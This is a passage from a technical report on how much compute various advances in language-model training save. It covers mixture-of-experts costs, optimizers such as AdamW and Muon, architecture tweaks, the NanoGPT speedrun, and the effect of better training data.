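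### Costs that FLOP counts leave out

An MoE needs memory for all its experts, even those a given token doesn't use. At two bytes per parameter, Ling-mini-beta takes up about 35 gigabytes, and the dense model it roughly matched takes up about 12 (calculated). Training takes several times more memory, because the optimizer stores extra numbers for every parameter. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) therefore treats memory as a limit alongside compute. According to Li and colleagues, it found that a large enough MoE, trained on more tokens, can still beat a dense model with the same total parameters.

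Large MoE models usually spread their experts across many chips. At each MoE layer, tokens must travel to the chips that hold their experts, and the results must travel back. Chips also work most efficiently on large blocks of numbers, but routing splits the work into smaller blocks. MoE training therefore tends to have lower utilization, which is the share of a chip's maximum speed that training achieves.

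Li and colleagues trained their second dense model with 1.8 times the compute, partly to allow for the MoE's lower hardware utilization. Their 2-billion-parameter MoE didn't quite match it. If an MoE's utilization is about 70% of a dense model's, a 1.4x gain in FLOP saves no training time, while a 7x gain still cuts training time by a factor of about 5.

Krajewski and colleagues measured training time directly for a small MoE on an Nvidia A100 chip. Experts one eighth of the standard size gave the best results. Halving them again made training slower overall, because the extra routing took more time than the smaller experts saved.

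An MoE can also need much more text than a dense model. At 20% activation, Li and colleagues' MoE used 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense model with the same compute. When they instead repeated the dense model's smaller dataset, the MoE still had a lower prediction error than the dense model. But repetition damaged the 7-billion-parameter MoE's factual knowledge, and its score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 32.9% to 24.6%, about the same as guessing among four answers.

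## Optimizers

An optimizer adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of text, whereas the changes described so far alter the model or the amount of text it reads. With a better optimizer, the model reaches the same loss after fewer batches.

Developers have switched optimizers twice on a large scale. They moved from stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to Adam when transformers arrived, and since 2025 many have moved from AdamW, a version of Adam, to Muon. In a small transformer, AdamW was about 1.7x as efficient as SGD. One laboratory claimed that Muon doubled efficiency again, but its gain over a carefully tuned AdamW seems to be 1.1x to 1.4x for models of up to about a billion parameters. Both gains depend on the batch size.

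### SGD, Adam and AdamW

After each batch, the backward calculation produces a gradient g, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter increased. SGD moves every parameter a short distance in the opposite direction. Because one batch is a noisy sample of the text, developers usually add momentum, a running total of recent gradients that cancels some of the noise:

m = β × (previous m) + g

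w = (previous w) − η × m

Here w is a parameter, η is the learning rate, and β sets how slowly old gradients fade.

SGD applies the same learning rate to parameters whose gradients can differ enormously in size. Adam also tracks the average squared gradient of each parameter, v, and divides by its square root:

m = β₁ × (previous m) + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × (previous v) + (1 − β₂) × g²

w = (previous w) − η × m/(√v + ε)

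The constant ε prevents division by zero. If one parameter's gradient is steadily 0.001 and another's is steadily 1, SGD moves the second parameter 1,000 times as far as the first, while Adam moves both by about η.

AdamW changes how Adam handles weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly toward zero to stop it from growing too large. The older method added this pull to the gradient, so Adam divided it by √v as well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this made the decay weaker for some parameters than for others. AdamW instead subtracts η × λ × (previous w) as a separate term, where λ is the strength of the decay. Gundlach and colleagues found a negligible difference between Adam and AdamW in their small transformers.

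### What Adam saved

In the same experiments, a transformer of 3.6 million parameters needed 1.67 times as much compute with SGD as with AdamW to reach a loss of 5.3. The two optimizers had nearly the same scaling exponent, so the gain from AdamW probably doesn't depend on scale. But the SGD runs were less stable, and Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with SGD when batches exceeded 128 sequences.

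They measured the 1.67x with batches of only 64 sequences, or about 8,000 tokens. They took this setting from a study that looked for conditions in which SGD works well. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, trained a 160-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens with three batch sizes, tuning the learning rate and momentum for both optimizers. SGD matched Adam at the smallest batch size and fell further behind as batches grew. SGD did slightly better than Adam on a one-billion-parameter model with about 16,000 tokens per batch.

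Larger batches mean fewer updates for the same amount of text. Adam can make more progress per update when the batch is larger, up to a point, while SGD hardly can. Given enough extra updates, SGD caught up with Adam at larger batch sizes too.

Small batches are impractical for a large model because each update has to wait for the one before it. *Dion* (2025) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million, which took about a million updates. Batches of 16,000 tokens would have required about a billion (calculated). Adam's main contribution may therefore have been to let developers spread each update across thousands of chips. The 1.67x figure doesn't measure this, and Adam's gain over SGD could be far greater at the batch sizes used in large training runs.

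The evidence that SGD scales as well as newer optimizers is also limited to small batches. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) trained models of about 100 million parameters with batches of a million tokens, and the loss fell faster with added data under Muon than under SGD. Srećković and colleagues would expect SGD to perform poorly with batches that large.

### How Muon works

Most of a transformer's parameters belong to large matrices. Adam adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon adjusts each matrix as a whole. Keller Jordan and colleagues developed Muon for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in fast training. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., 2025) describes a version for large models.

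It starts by adding up recent gradients in a momentum matrix M, much as SGD does:

M = 0.95 × (previous M) + G

G is the gradient for the whole matrix. Any matrix can be split into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. If a few directions in M are much stronger than the rest, an update proportional to M would mostly change the model in those few. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths nearly equal, which is called orthogonalization. In symbols, it replaces M = UΣVᵀ with approximately O = UVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values. The update is then:

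W = (previous W) − η × (0.2 × √max(A, B) × O + λ × (previous W))

A and B are the numbers of rows and columns. The factor in front of O gives the update about the same average size as an AdamW update, so Liu and colleagues could reuse the learning rate and weight decay they had chosen for AdamW.

Muon approximates O with a procedure called Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. It divides M by its overall size, so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeats this step five times:

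X = a × X + b × (XXᵀ)X + c × (XXᵀ)²X

with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Each pass leaves the directions alone and turns every singular value x into ax + bx³ + cx⁵. If M has one direction of strength 0.5 and another of strength 0.01, five passes turn these into about 0.77 and 0.70 (calculated). The weaker direction started with a fiftieth of the stronger one's strength and ends with about nine tenths. Liu and colleagues found that ten passes made the result more accurate but didn't improve the trained model.

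Developers who use Muon normally still use AdamW for the token embeddings, the output layer and parameters that don't form matrices. For the remaining parameters, Muon saves memory by storing one running statistic per parameter, where AdamW stores two.

### 2x or 1.1x

Liu and colleagues, mostly at Moonshot AI, trained five dense models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters with both Muon and AdamW. Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss, a 1.9x efficiency gain.

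"Muon Is Scalable for LLM Training" reports scaling laws that suggest Muon's efficiency gain over AdamW shrinks with compute. It fits loss as 2.608/C^0.054 for AdamW and 2.506/C^0.052 for Muon, without a separate irreducible loss. If C is in petaFLOP/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), which gives sensible losses here, the gain is 2.2x for the smallest models tested and 2.0x for the largest. At 10²⁵ FLOP it would be only about 1.4x (calculated). The exponents differ so little that this decline could be noise, but the fits give no reason to expect the gain to grow.

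In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues found much smaller gains. They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. For each optimizer, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. They tuned only the smaller models this way and used the trends to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models.

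They then calculated how many training tokens AdamW would have needed to match each of the other optimizers. Since the compared models were the same size, the ratio of tokens is also the ratio of compute, apart from the optimizer's own operations. No optimizer gained more than about 1.4x over AdamW. Muon's gain fell to about 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters, where a minor variant of AdamW did about as well. At that size, Muon also no longer improved benchmark scores, averaging 67.0 against 67.2 for AdamW.

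| Source | Models | Muon's gain over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters | about 1.9x |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.1 billion parameters | 1.3x to 1.4x |
| Wen and colleagues | 1.2 billion parameters | about 1.1x |

Two more papers support the lower figures. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10 to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW, a gain of 1.11x to 1.18x. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again finds a gain of about 1.1x for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. The Hyperball variant, which keeps the norm of each weight matrix fixed, raises the gain to between 1.2x and 1.3x, and its advantage grows with longer training.

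### Why optimizer claims shrink

Optimizers usually save so little compute that ordinary tuning can produce gains of the same size. In an example from Wen and colleagues, a longer warmup and a smaller batch lowered a small AdamW model's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. That is equivalent to a compute gain of about 1.3x, using the irreducible loss and scaling exponent from Gundlach and colleagues, though the estimate is rough because the tokenizers differ. A researcher who used those settings only for a new optimizer would report a 1.3x gain that came from the tuning.

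Many papers compared a new optimizer with AdamW at the settings published for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues showed that raising the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as efficient at those settings for a model of 100 million parameters. Using identical settings for both optimizers doesn't make the comparison fair, because the best settings differ between optimizers. The best weight decay, for example, was about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

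A comparison can be unfair even when the older optimizer was tuned in good faith. The paper introducing Sophia, another optimizer with a claimed gain of 2x, compared it with AdamW at a tuned learning rate, but the software didn't fully shuffle the training text. As a result, AdamW needed a much lower learning rate than it otherwise would have. Wen and colleagues shuffled the text properly and found no significant gain from Sophia in models of under 500 million parameters.

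The same problem affects improvements to Muon. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) tested a new way of setting Muon's weight decay and found that about 90% of the reported gain disappeared at small scale once the older method was tuned as carefully. The remaining gain was consistent and grew with model size, so the gain measured in a fair comparison doesn't always shrink as models grow.

Comparisons made partway through training can also mislead. Some optimizers benefit more than others when the learning rate drops near the end of a run, so the ranking can change. In a related case, when Liu and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model, Muon without weight decay was ahead early on, but Muon with weight decay had the lower loss by the end.

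Despite this, their main comparison at larger scale used unfinished models, so it doesn't show how the finished models would have differed. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion total parameters, called Moonlight, and a version that differed only in its optimizer. They compared the two after 1.2 trillion of a planned 5.7 trillion training tokens, before the learning rate had fallen to its minimum. The model trained with Muon scored 37.2 on HumanEval, a programming test, against 29.3 for the other, but the two were nearly equal on the MMLU exam questions, at 60.4 and 60.2.

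Batch size can also affect how optimizers rank. According to Wen and colleagues, a similar study by Semenov and colleagues ranked two refinements of Adam above Muon, probably because its most carefully tuned experiments used batches of at most 100,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, which favour optimizers that average out the noise.

None of this fully explains the 1.9x from Liu and colleagues, who searched for good AdamW settings and did not tune Muon separately. Their AdamW learning rate of about 0.0009 for a 545-million-parameter model may still have been too low, since Wen and colleagues generally found 0.004 to 0.008 best at a similar size. That comparison is only suggestive because the two groups used different data and model designs. Liu and colleagues also used fairly large batches, of 0.8 to 2.1 million tokens, which tend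 to favour Muon.

### Tests on larger models

Wen and colleagues fitted scaling laws to 16 of their runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Larger experiments haven't confirmed this.

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports training runs at Nvidia with up to 72 billion total parameters and up to 3 trillion tokens. On a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW at the same batch size and did slightly better on most groups of benchmarks. The run used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, far more than any in Wen and colleagues' study.

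Khona and colleagues don't report a compute-equivalent gain, and they matched learning rates by update size instead of tuning each optimizer separately. In their test with 72 billion total parameters, the Muon run also used twice the batch size of the AdamW run and, unlike the AdamW run, increased it gradually at the start. Muon scored higher on programming (63.5 to 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 to 84.0).

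In the Hyperball study, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 159 billion tokens finished with a loss 0.04 lower using Muon with Hyperball than using AdamW. From the refitted Chinchilla formula, we calculate that closing a gap that large at this scale would take about twice the compute. However, both runs used hand-picked settings, so some of the gap could come from poor tuning of AdamW.

These results make it unlikely that Muon's advantage disappears at around 7 billion parameters. They can't establish whether it is 1.1x or 2x, because no published comparison at this scale gave both optimizers the kind of tuning that shrank the gains on small models.

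### Saving time instead of operations

Muon's clearest advantage in the Nvidia experiments was that it tolerated very large batches. Khona and colleagues normally used 25 million tokens per batch. As they increased the batch size, AdamW did worse, while Muon and SOAP, another matrix-based optimizer, remained stable up to 100 million tokens.

Tripling the batch size for the 30-billion-parameter model cuts the number of updates from about 120,000 to about 40,000 (calculated). Muon with the tripled batch roughly matched AdamW with the normal one, scoring 74.0 on MMLU against AdamW's 73.4, and 61.9 on programming against 62.2. Both runs used about the same number of operations, so the compute-equivalent gain was close to 1x. But a developer with three times as many chips could finish training in perhaps a third of the time.

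Larger batches also reduce Muon's overhead as a share of training compute. For a square matrix of width u, five Newton-Schulz passes take about 30u operations per parameter, while training takes about 6 per parameter for every token in the batch. The overhead is therefore about 5u divided by the number of tokens in the batch. At a width of 4,096, this is 4% for batches of half a million tokens and less than 0.1% for 25 million (calculated).

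The overhead in time can be much higher. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the optimizers on two small language models and two image models. Muon won every comparison with equal data, but its calculations took more than half of the training time, and AdamW was faster overall on the language models. In *Spectral Allocation* (2026), Newton-Schulz took 8.8% of training time on a billion-parameter model, while Liu and colleagues report that the whole optimizer usually takes 1 to 3% in large runs. *Dion* cites a theoretical overhead of 0.5% for a model the size of Llama 3 405B, but notes that existing software makes different chips repeat some of the work.

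A compute-equivalent gain can also understate the value of stability. Khona and colleagues saw fewer loss spikes (sudden jumps in the loss) with Muon. A bad spike can force a developer to restart training from an earlier copy of the model, and comparisons between successful runs leave out that wasted compute.

### Muon in large models

Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon called MuonClip to train Kimi K2, a large open model, on 15.5 trillion tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that the run had no loss spikes. GLM-4.5, another large open model from China, also used Muon. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that by July 2026 the published recipes of open frontier models had converged on Muon for their weight matrices.

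This is good evidence that Muon works at full scale, since a developer risks a lot of compute by choosing an unreliable optimizer for such a run. It doesn't show how much compute Muon saved, because developers haven't published matching AdamW runs for the large models. They could have chosen Muon because it uses less memory, tolerates larger batches or trains more smoothly, even if it saved hardly any operations. Moonshot AI's choice is also weak confirmation of the 2x claim, because the company had made that claim itself.

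Muon's wide adoption doesn't show that it is the best optimizer available. The open frontier models typically train on several hundred tokens per active parameter, and at 320 tokens per parameter, Wen and colleagues found that SOAP did better than Muon on models of 130 and 300 million parameters. Khona and colleagues also found that an improved version of SOAP did slightly better than Muon, but SOAP needs much more memory and is harder to split across chips.

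## Small changes to architecture and recipe

Since 2017, developers have changed many smaller parts of the transformer and the way they train it. In tests on a small model, no single change halved the training compute, and most saved less than a third. Together, small changes can still save a lot. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun made a small model train 31 times as fast, largely through minor changes. Recipes published for general use improved by a factor of only about 3.7 between 2019 and 2025.

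### One component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues trained a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They tried at least three learning rates for every version.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87x |
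| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU activation | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09x |
| Best learning-rate schedule of three | The other two | less than 1.05x |

Normalization rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, so that values don't grow or shrink too much as they pass through the network. The transformer of 2017 did this after each layer, and newer ones do it before:

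2017: x = Norm(x + Layer(x))

Newer: x = x + Layer(Norm(x))

In the newer version, x itself passes from the first layer to the last without being rescaled, which makes it easier for corrections to travel back during training. LayerNorm and RMSNorm are both ways of rescaling, but only LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the numbers.

A model needs a position encoding because the attention formula doesn't account for the order of the tokens. The sinusoidal method adds fixed sine and cosine values for each position to the token's embedding before the first layer. Rotary encoding instead rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position. Position then affects the dot product of a query at position m and a key at position n only through the difference m − n.

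GeLU and SwiGLU are used in the feed-forward network. GeLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones toward zero. SwiGLU uses an extra matrix to compute a second list of numbers and multiplies the two lists, so that one can strengthen or weaken parts of the other. The gain of 1.17x already accounts for the extra matrix.

The learning-rate schedules differ only in how they lower the rate after the warmup: linearly, along a cosine curve, or in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of updates.

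Each of these runs used only about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, roughly eight million times less than the 2023 budget in the reconstruction (calculated). Gundlach and colleagues chose a loss of 5.3 for the test because it was the lowest that every version reached. At that loss, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 0.5%, so the test covers only the start of learning.

Some of the gains could be quite different in a larger model or with longer sequences. The sequences were only 128 tokens long, and Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain from rotary encoding to depend on length. They cite estimates of 1.7x from Sanderson and colleagues and 1.1x to 1.3x from Biderman and colleagues. The model also had only about four layers (calculated from its published proportions), and the position of the normalization may matter more in a deep network.

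In the scaling experiment, a transformer with four of the older choices improved with compute at nearly the same rate as a modern one, which is some evidence that the gains from these changes depend little on scale. But the experiment only tested models of up to 29 million parameters. Multiplying the gains in the table would overstate the total, because the components affect one another.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

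The speedrun tests many changes together. Contestants train a language model of about 124 million parameters on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The fastest to reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, holds the record. They may change almost anything except the stream of text. Because the final loss varies from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show that their average meets the target.

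METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors in the contest between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The table shows some of the early records. The times are from the contest's list, which Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* reproduces, and the gains are calculated from them.

| Record | Main changes | Minutes before and after | Gain |
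|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | 45 to 31.4 | 1.43x |
| 3 | Muon optimizer | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26x |
| 5 | New activation function, normalized queries and keys, new starting values | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47x |
| 12 | Much longer context with FlexAttention, a faster way to compute selected parts of attention | 7.2 to 5.03 | 1.43x |
| 18 | Tighter limit on the model's output scores | 3.57 to 3.4 | 1.05x |
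| 21 | Smaller batches | 2.99 to 2.93 | 1.02x |

The gains soon became much smaller. Up to record 20, each record cut the time by an average of 13%. The next 57 cut it by an average of 1.3% each, and together they only about halved it (both calculated).

A typical later change altered how the code divides text among the chips. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* explains that some FineWeb documents are as long as 70,000 tokens, while one update uses about 262,000, so a single document could make up a quarter of a batch. After the change, each chip receives only the first 2,048 tokens of at least 16 different documents, which makes the gradients less noisy.

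### Which ideas made it faster

METR used the AI programming tool Claude Code to help classify every record by how hard the idea was to find. A "shallow" change might adjust one setting or install a newer library. A "moderate" change adapts a known technique and takes some expertise, while a "deep" one is new or comes from an unexpected source. METR reserved "breakthrough" for new research that others adopted widely, and gave Muon as its example.

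Shallow and moderate changes together produced about 21x of the 31x gain, or nearly 90% on a log scale, which leaves about 1.5x for deeper changes (calculated). The labels describe the contestant's work, not all the work behind an idea. For example, METR treats the switch to FlexAttention as essentially a migration to an existing library, although the library itself is sophisticated.

METR also classified the records by where the ideas came from:

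| Origin of the idea | Combined gain | Log share (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | 6.7x | 55% |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0x | 32% |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6x | 14% |

Most of the early records used existing research. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while a third of the later records introduced one. Later contestants had more original ideas but gained less from each, probably because earlier contestants had already used the best published techniques.

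Each gain has taken a fairly steady amount of work since January 2025. METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers imply that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of labour. Halving the training time again at that rate would take about 1,100 hours (calculated). The estimate is very rough, and the hours needed would rise if good ideas became harder to find.

Gains this small are also easy to confuse with noise. When METR had AI agents work on the speedrun, the best scores from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to improve. METR then re-ran the agents' final code and found no improvement over the starting version.

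### Fewer operations or faster ones

Speed records up to early 2025 seem to have come mostly from saving compute, with little contribution from doing the same operations faster. The original run used 10 billion tokens and took 45 minutes, while a three-minute record used 0.73 billion, according to Ecosyste.ms. The model stayed about the same size, so the number of operations fell roughly 14-fold, compared with a 15-fold fall in time (calculated).

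The speedrun's pace greatly exaggerates the usual rate of progress. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.6x a year (calculated). But the contest began with a reproduction of GPT-2, a model from 2019, so the early records could use five years of published research at once. Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, the same gain is only about 1.6x a year.

Hans Gundlach and Parker Whitfill each analysed progress since the original GPT-2. METR reports that both found FLOP efficiency improving by about 1.6x to 1.7x a year. Their totals differ much more, with Whitfill estimating a 707-fold reduction in training time on fixed hardware and Gundlach estimating a reduction in cost of about 75-fold.

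A gain of 1.6x to 1.7x a year compounds to between 27x and 41x over seven years. Whitfill's total would then imply a further gain of roughly 17x to 26x from performing operations faster, through methods such as FlashAttention and less precise number formats. Gundlach's would leave only 2x to 3x (all calculated). The difference between the two totals therefore seems to come mainly from the gain in software speed, and much less from the reduction in the number of operations.

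A third figure also includes the effect of cheaper chips. Training GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy, whose GPT-2 reproduction was the starting point for the speedrun, needed $73 to beat its score on a set of 22 tests. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that the cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5x a year.

### How far the speedrun generalizes

The starting point also had a poorly set learning rate. Record 2 tuned it and added rotary encoding at the same time, so some of its 1.43x gain came from correcting the learning rate.

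Contestants also have a strong incentive to fit their methods to one model size, one dataset and one target loss. Ecosyste.ms quotes the organiser, Keller Jordan, as agreeing that some methods probably won't work in larger models, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as the limit on output scores.

Jordan tested the October 2024 version on a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. That is a 2.5x reduction in cost, while the records set by then had cut training time at the original size by about 3.4x to 3.8x (calculated). Much of the gain carried over to a model 12 times as large, although the two tests don't measure the same thing. Most of the records were set after this test.

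The contest also excludes some changes that save compute. In January 2025, when the record was 2.99 minutes, one contestant finished in 2.77 minutes with a tokenizer whose vocabulary was about half as large. Ecosyste.ms lists the run as outside the rules because contestants must keep the original tokens.

### Recipes and training text

The speedrun can't measure the benefit of better training text, because everyone uses the same text. Patel and Han (2026) varied both the text and the recipe in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, published on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website.

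The study used one openly published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and differ in their optimizers, position encodings, normalization, activation functions and weight initialization. The collections range from OpenWebText, made up of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which is heavily filtered text from across the web.

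They trained models on budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each combination of recipe and text, they tried several model sizes to find the best split of compute between model size and data. Every run used the same tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens. Losses on different text collections aren't comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

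With the 2019 version's compute fixed at 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer recipes gave an efficiency gain of 3.7x and the newer training text gave 12.0x. On a log scale, the text accounts for about two thirds of the product of these gains (calculated).

Patel and Han also trained one model for each of the 49 combinations of recipe and text, using 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per model. A formula that adds a fixed number of points for the recipe and a fixed number for the text explained 88% of the variation in scores. The rest could come from noise or from recipes that work unusually well or badly with particular text. They conclude that improvements to the recipe and to the text are mostly independent.

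However, the compute gains overlap much more than this suggests. Updating both the recipe and the text from their 2019 versions to their 2025 versions gave a gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. The separate gains of 3.7x and 12.0x would multiply to 44x (both calculated). The additive formula describes scores at a single budget, and the same number of points can be worth different amounts of compute at different budgets.

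The overlap makes it hard to say how much of the gain came from the recipes. If better text comes first and contributes 12x, the recipes add only about 1.25x. If the recipes come first and contribute 3.7x, the text adds slightly more, about 4x. The recipes' log share of the 15x could therefore be between 8% and 48% (calculated).

### What could change the 3.7x and the 12x

The recipe gain depends on how well each recipe was tuned. Patel and Han measured the best learning rate at five combinations of model size and data, then fitted a formula to set it for the other runs. For OLMo-2, they used settings that Ai2 had published for small models. If the fitted learning rates suited the older recipes less well than Ai2's settings suited OLMo-2, the 3.7x estimate is too high. Patel and Han expect the true uncertainty in the recipe gains to be larger than their error bars.

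The scores are noisy. For example, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, the recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, scored worse than GPT-2's, even though it reached a lower loss on a common set of web text.

The measured gain from training text also depends on the benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, scored much worse than those trained on OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that this material does little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The collections could rank quite differently on programming tests.

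Better text may also matter less in larger models. Patel and Han give three reasons:

- A small model has little room to store what it reads, so poor text does more harm. A large model may be able to learn from useful and useless pages together.
- Strict filtering leaves less text, and a large training run would have to repeat it many times. They argue that a larger collection of lower average quality then works better.
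- Developers often overtrain large models, which makes the shortage worse.

The advantage of a much bigger collection could instead grow with larger training budgets, because larger runs on OpenWebText would have to repeat pages. OpenWebText contains only about 9 billion tokens. With 20 tokens per parameter, a run would use all of them at about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (calculated), just above the largest budget in the experiment.

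Gundlach and colleagues cite a larger study by Li and colleagues (2024), which compared collections of training text at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Most of the older web collections were within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency, but Li and colleagues claimed a tenfold gain for their new one. The two studies compared different collections, so they don't settle whether the gain from better text shrinks with scale.

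### Why the speedrun gained more

The speedrun and the published recipes show very different rates of progress at similar compute budgets. The recipes in Patel and Han's test improved by about 1.24x a year, compared with 1.6x to 1.7x for GPT-2-sized models in the analyses that METR cites. Over six years, these rates compound to about 3.6x and at least 17x (calculated).

Some of the gap probably exists because the contestants only had to optimize one small training run, whereas the developer of a published recipe has to choose settings that also work for larger models and longer texts. The 3.7x is therefore probably closer to what a typical developer gained from these changes at small scale, while the 31x shows how much an ambitious group can gain by optimizing for a single target.

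### What a single new change saves

Researchers continue to find improvements, including some that have worked in fairly large models. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested Canon layers, which give each token direct access to its nearest neighbours. A transformer normally has to use attention even to find out what the previous word was. A Canon layer adds a learned weighted sum of the numbers for the current token and the three before it:

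new h_t = h_t + w₀h_t + w₁h_(t−1) + w₂h_(t−2) + w₃h_(t−3)

Here h_t is the list of numbers for token t, and each w is a list of learned weights. Adding Canon layers at four points in every transformer layer increases the number of parameters by at most 0.15%.

Allen-Zhu trained transformers of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, with and without Canon layers. Each model had two runs, at the two learning rates that had worked best in earlier tests. The 8-billion-parameter model with Canon layers needed about 28% fewer tokens to reach the ordinary model's final score on the MMLU exam questions, a gain of about 1.39x (calculated). Across all sizes and amounts of text, the saving ranged from 25% to 37%. Canon layers made each training step 2 to 3% longer with the fastest version of the code.

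The gain was hard to detect in a smaller experiment, in which Allen-Zhu trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, because the differences were generally smaller than the variation between repeated runs. They became clear only with at least ten times as much text, but that text was also of better quality, which may be part of the reason. A developer who relied on the smaller experiment might have rejected a useful change.

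The 28% saving depends on the benchmark, however. MMLU scores moved up and down by 2 or 3 points during training, while the final improvement at 8 billion parameters was only 1.8 points. On a broader average of 13 benchmarks, the ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 57.7 after both 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens, so a token saving calculated from that average would mean little. Canon layers improved every summary measure in the transformer experiments, so the gain is unlikely to be all noise. The experiments also changed how the model used rotary encoding, so the measured saving reflects both changes together.

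Extra computation can cancel out a saving in tokens. Ordinary attention connects tokens only at the same depth, so early layers can't use what later layers computed about the previous token. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed Attention Latent Feedback, which gives early layers access to those results.

When a model writes text, it can reuse its results for the previous token with almost no extra compute. In training, however, reusing them would force the model to process tokens one at a time, like an LSTM. Xiong and colleagues instead process the whole text twice during the last quarter of training. The second pass uses results from the first, so the model can still process all tokens in parallel. The extra pass raises total training compute by about 25%.

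The method lowered the loss by 0.022 to 0.024 in all three mixture-of-experts models tested, which had 1.6 to 4 billion total parameters. An ordinary version of the smallest model would have needed 1.38 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. But the method increased compute 1.253-fold, so the net gain was only 1.10x (1.38 / 1.253).

Even that gain mostly disappears if the developer can choose the model's size. Xiong and colleagues report that using the extra 25% of compute to train a larger ordinary model works about as well. Their models were heavily overtrained, at 791 tokens per active parameter, so even a small reduction in loss would require a lot more text. A bigger model can achieve the same reduction with less compute.

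| Change | Saving in tokens | Gain after extra training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers, 8 billion parameters | 1.39x | about 1.4x |
| Attention Latent Feedback, same model size | 1.38x | 1.10x |
| Attention Latent Feedback, larger ordinary model allowed | not applicable | about 1x |

In the same tests, an older method that feeds back only the last layer's result gave a gain equivalent to training on 1.18x the tokens. It also needs two passes, so if it adds about as much compute as the newer method, it would use slightly more compute than it saves (calculated).

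### Stability and larger training runs

Patel and Han argue that the main value of better recipes is to make larger training runs possible, which compute savings don't measure. As models, contexts and chip clusters grow, gradients can become enormous or vanish, and chips can run out of memory. Many changes to normalization and starting values help prevent this, even if they save few operations in a small model. Gundlach and colleagues also note that RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules make training more reliable, although the measured gains from both are modest.

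Suppose an old recipe fails whenever a run exceeds 10²² FLOP, and a new one works at 10²⁴ FLOP but is no more efficient on smaller runs. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP would show a gain of 1x. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the gain would have no finite value, because the old recipe could not match the result with any amount of compute. A historical estimate could also miss this benefit, as it could for the transformer.

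The argument is plausible, but the experiment offers little evidence for it because Patel and Han stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOP, far below the budgets at which they expect the problems to be worst. They did see the gradients jump suddenly when they trained their version of the GPT-3 recipe on the Pile, so some older recipes can be unstable even in small runs.

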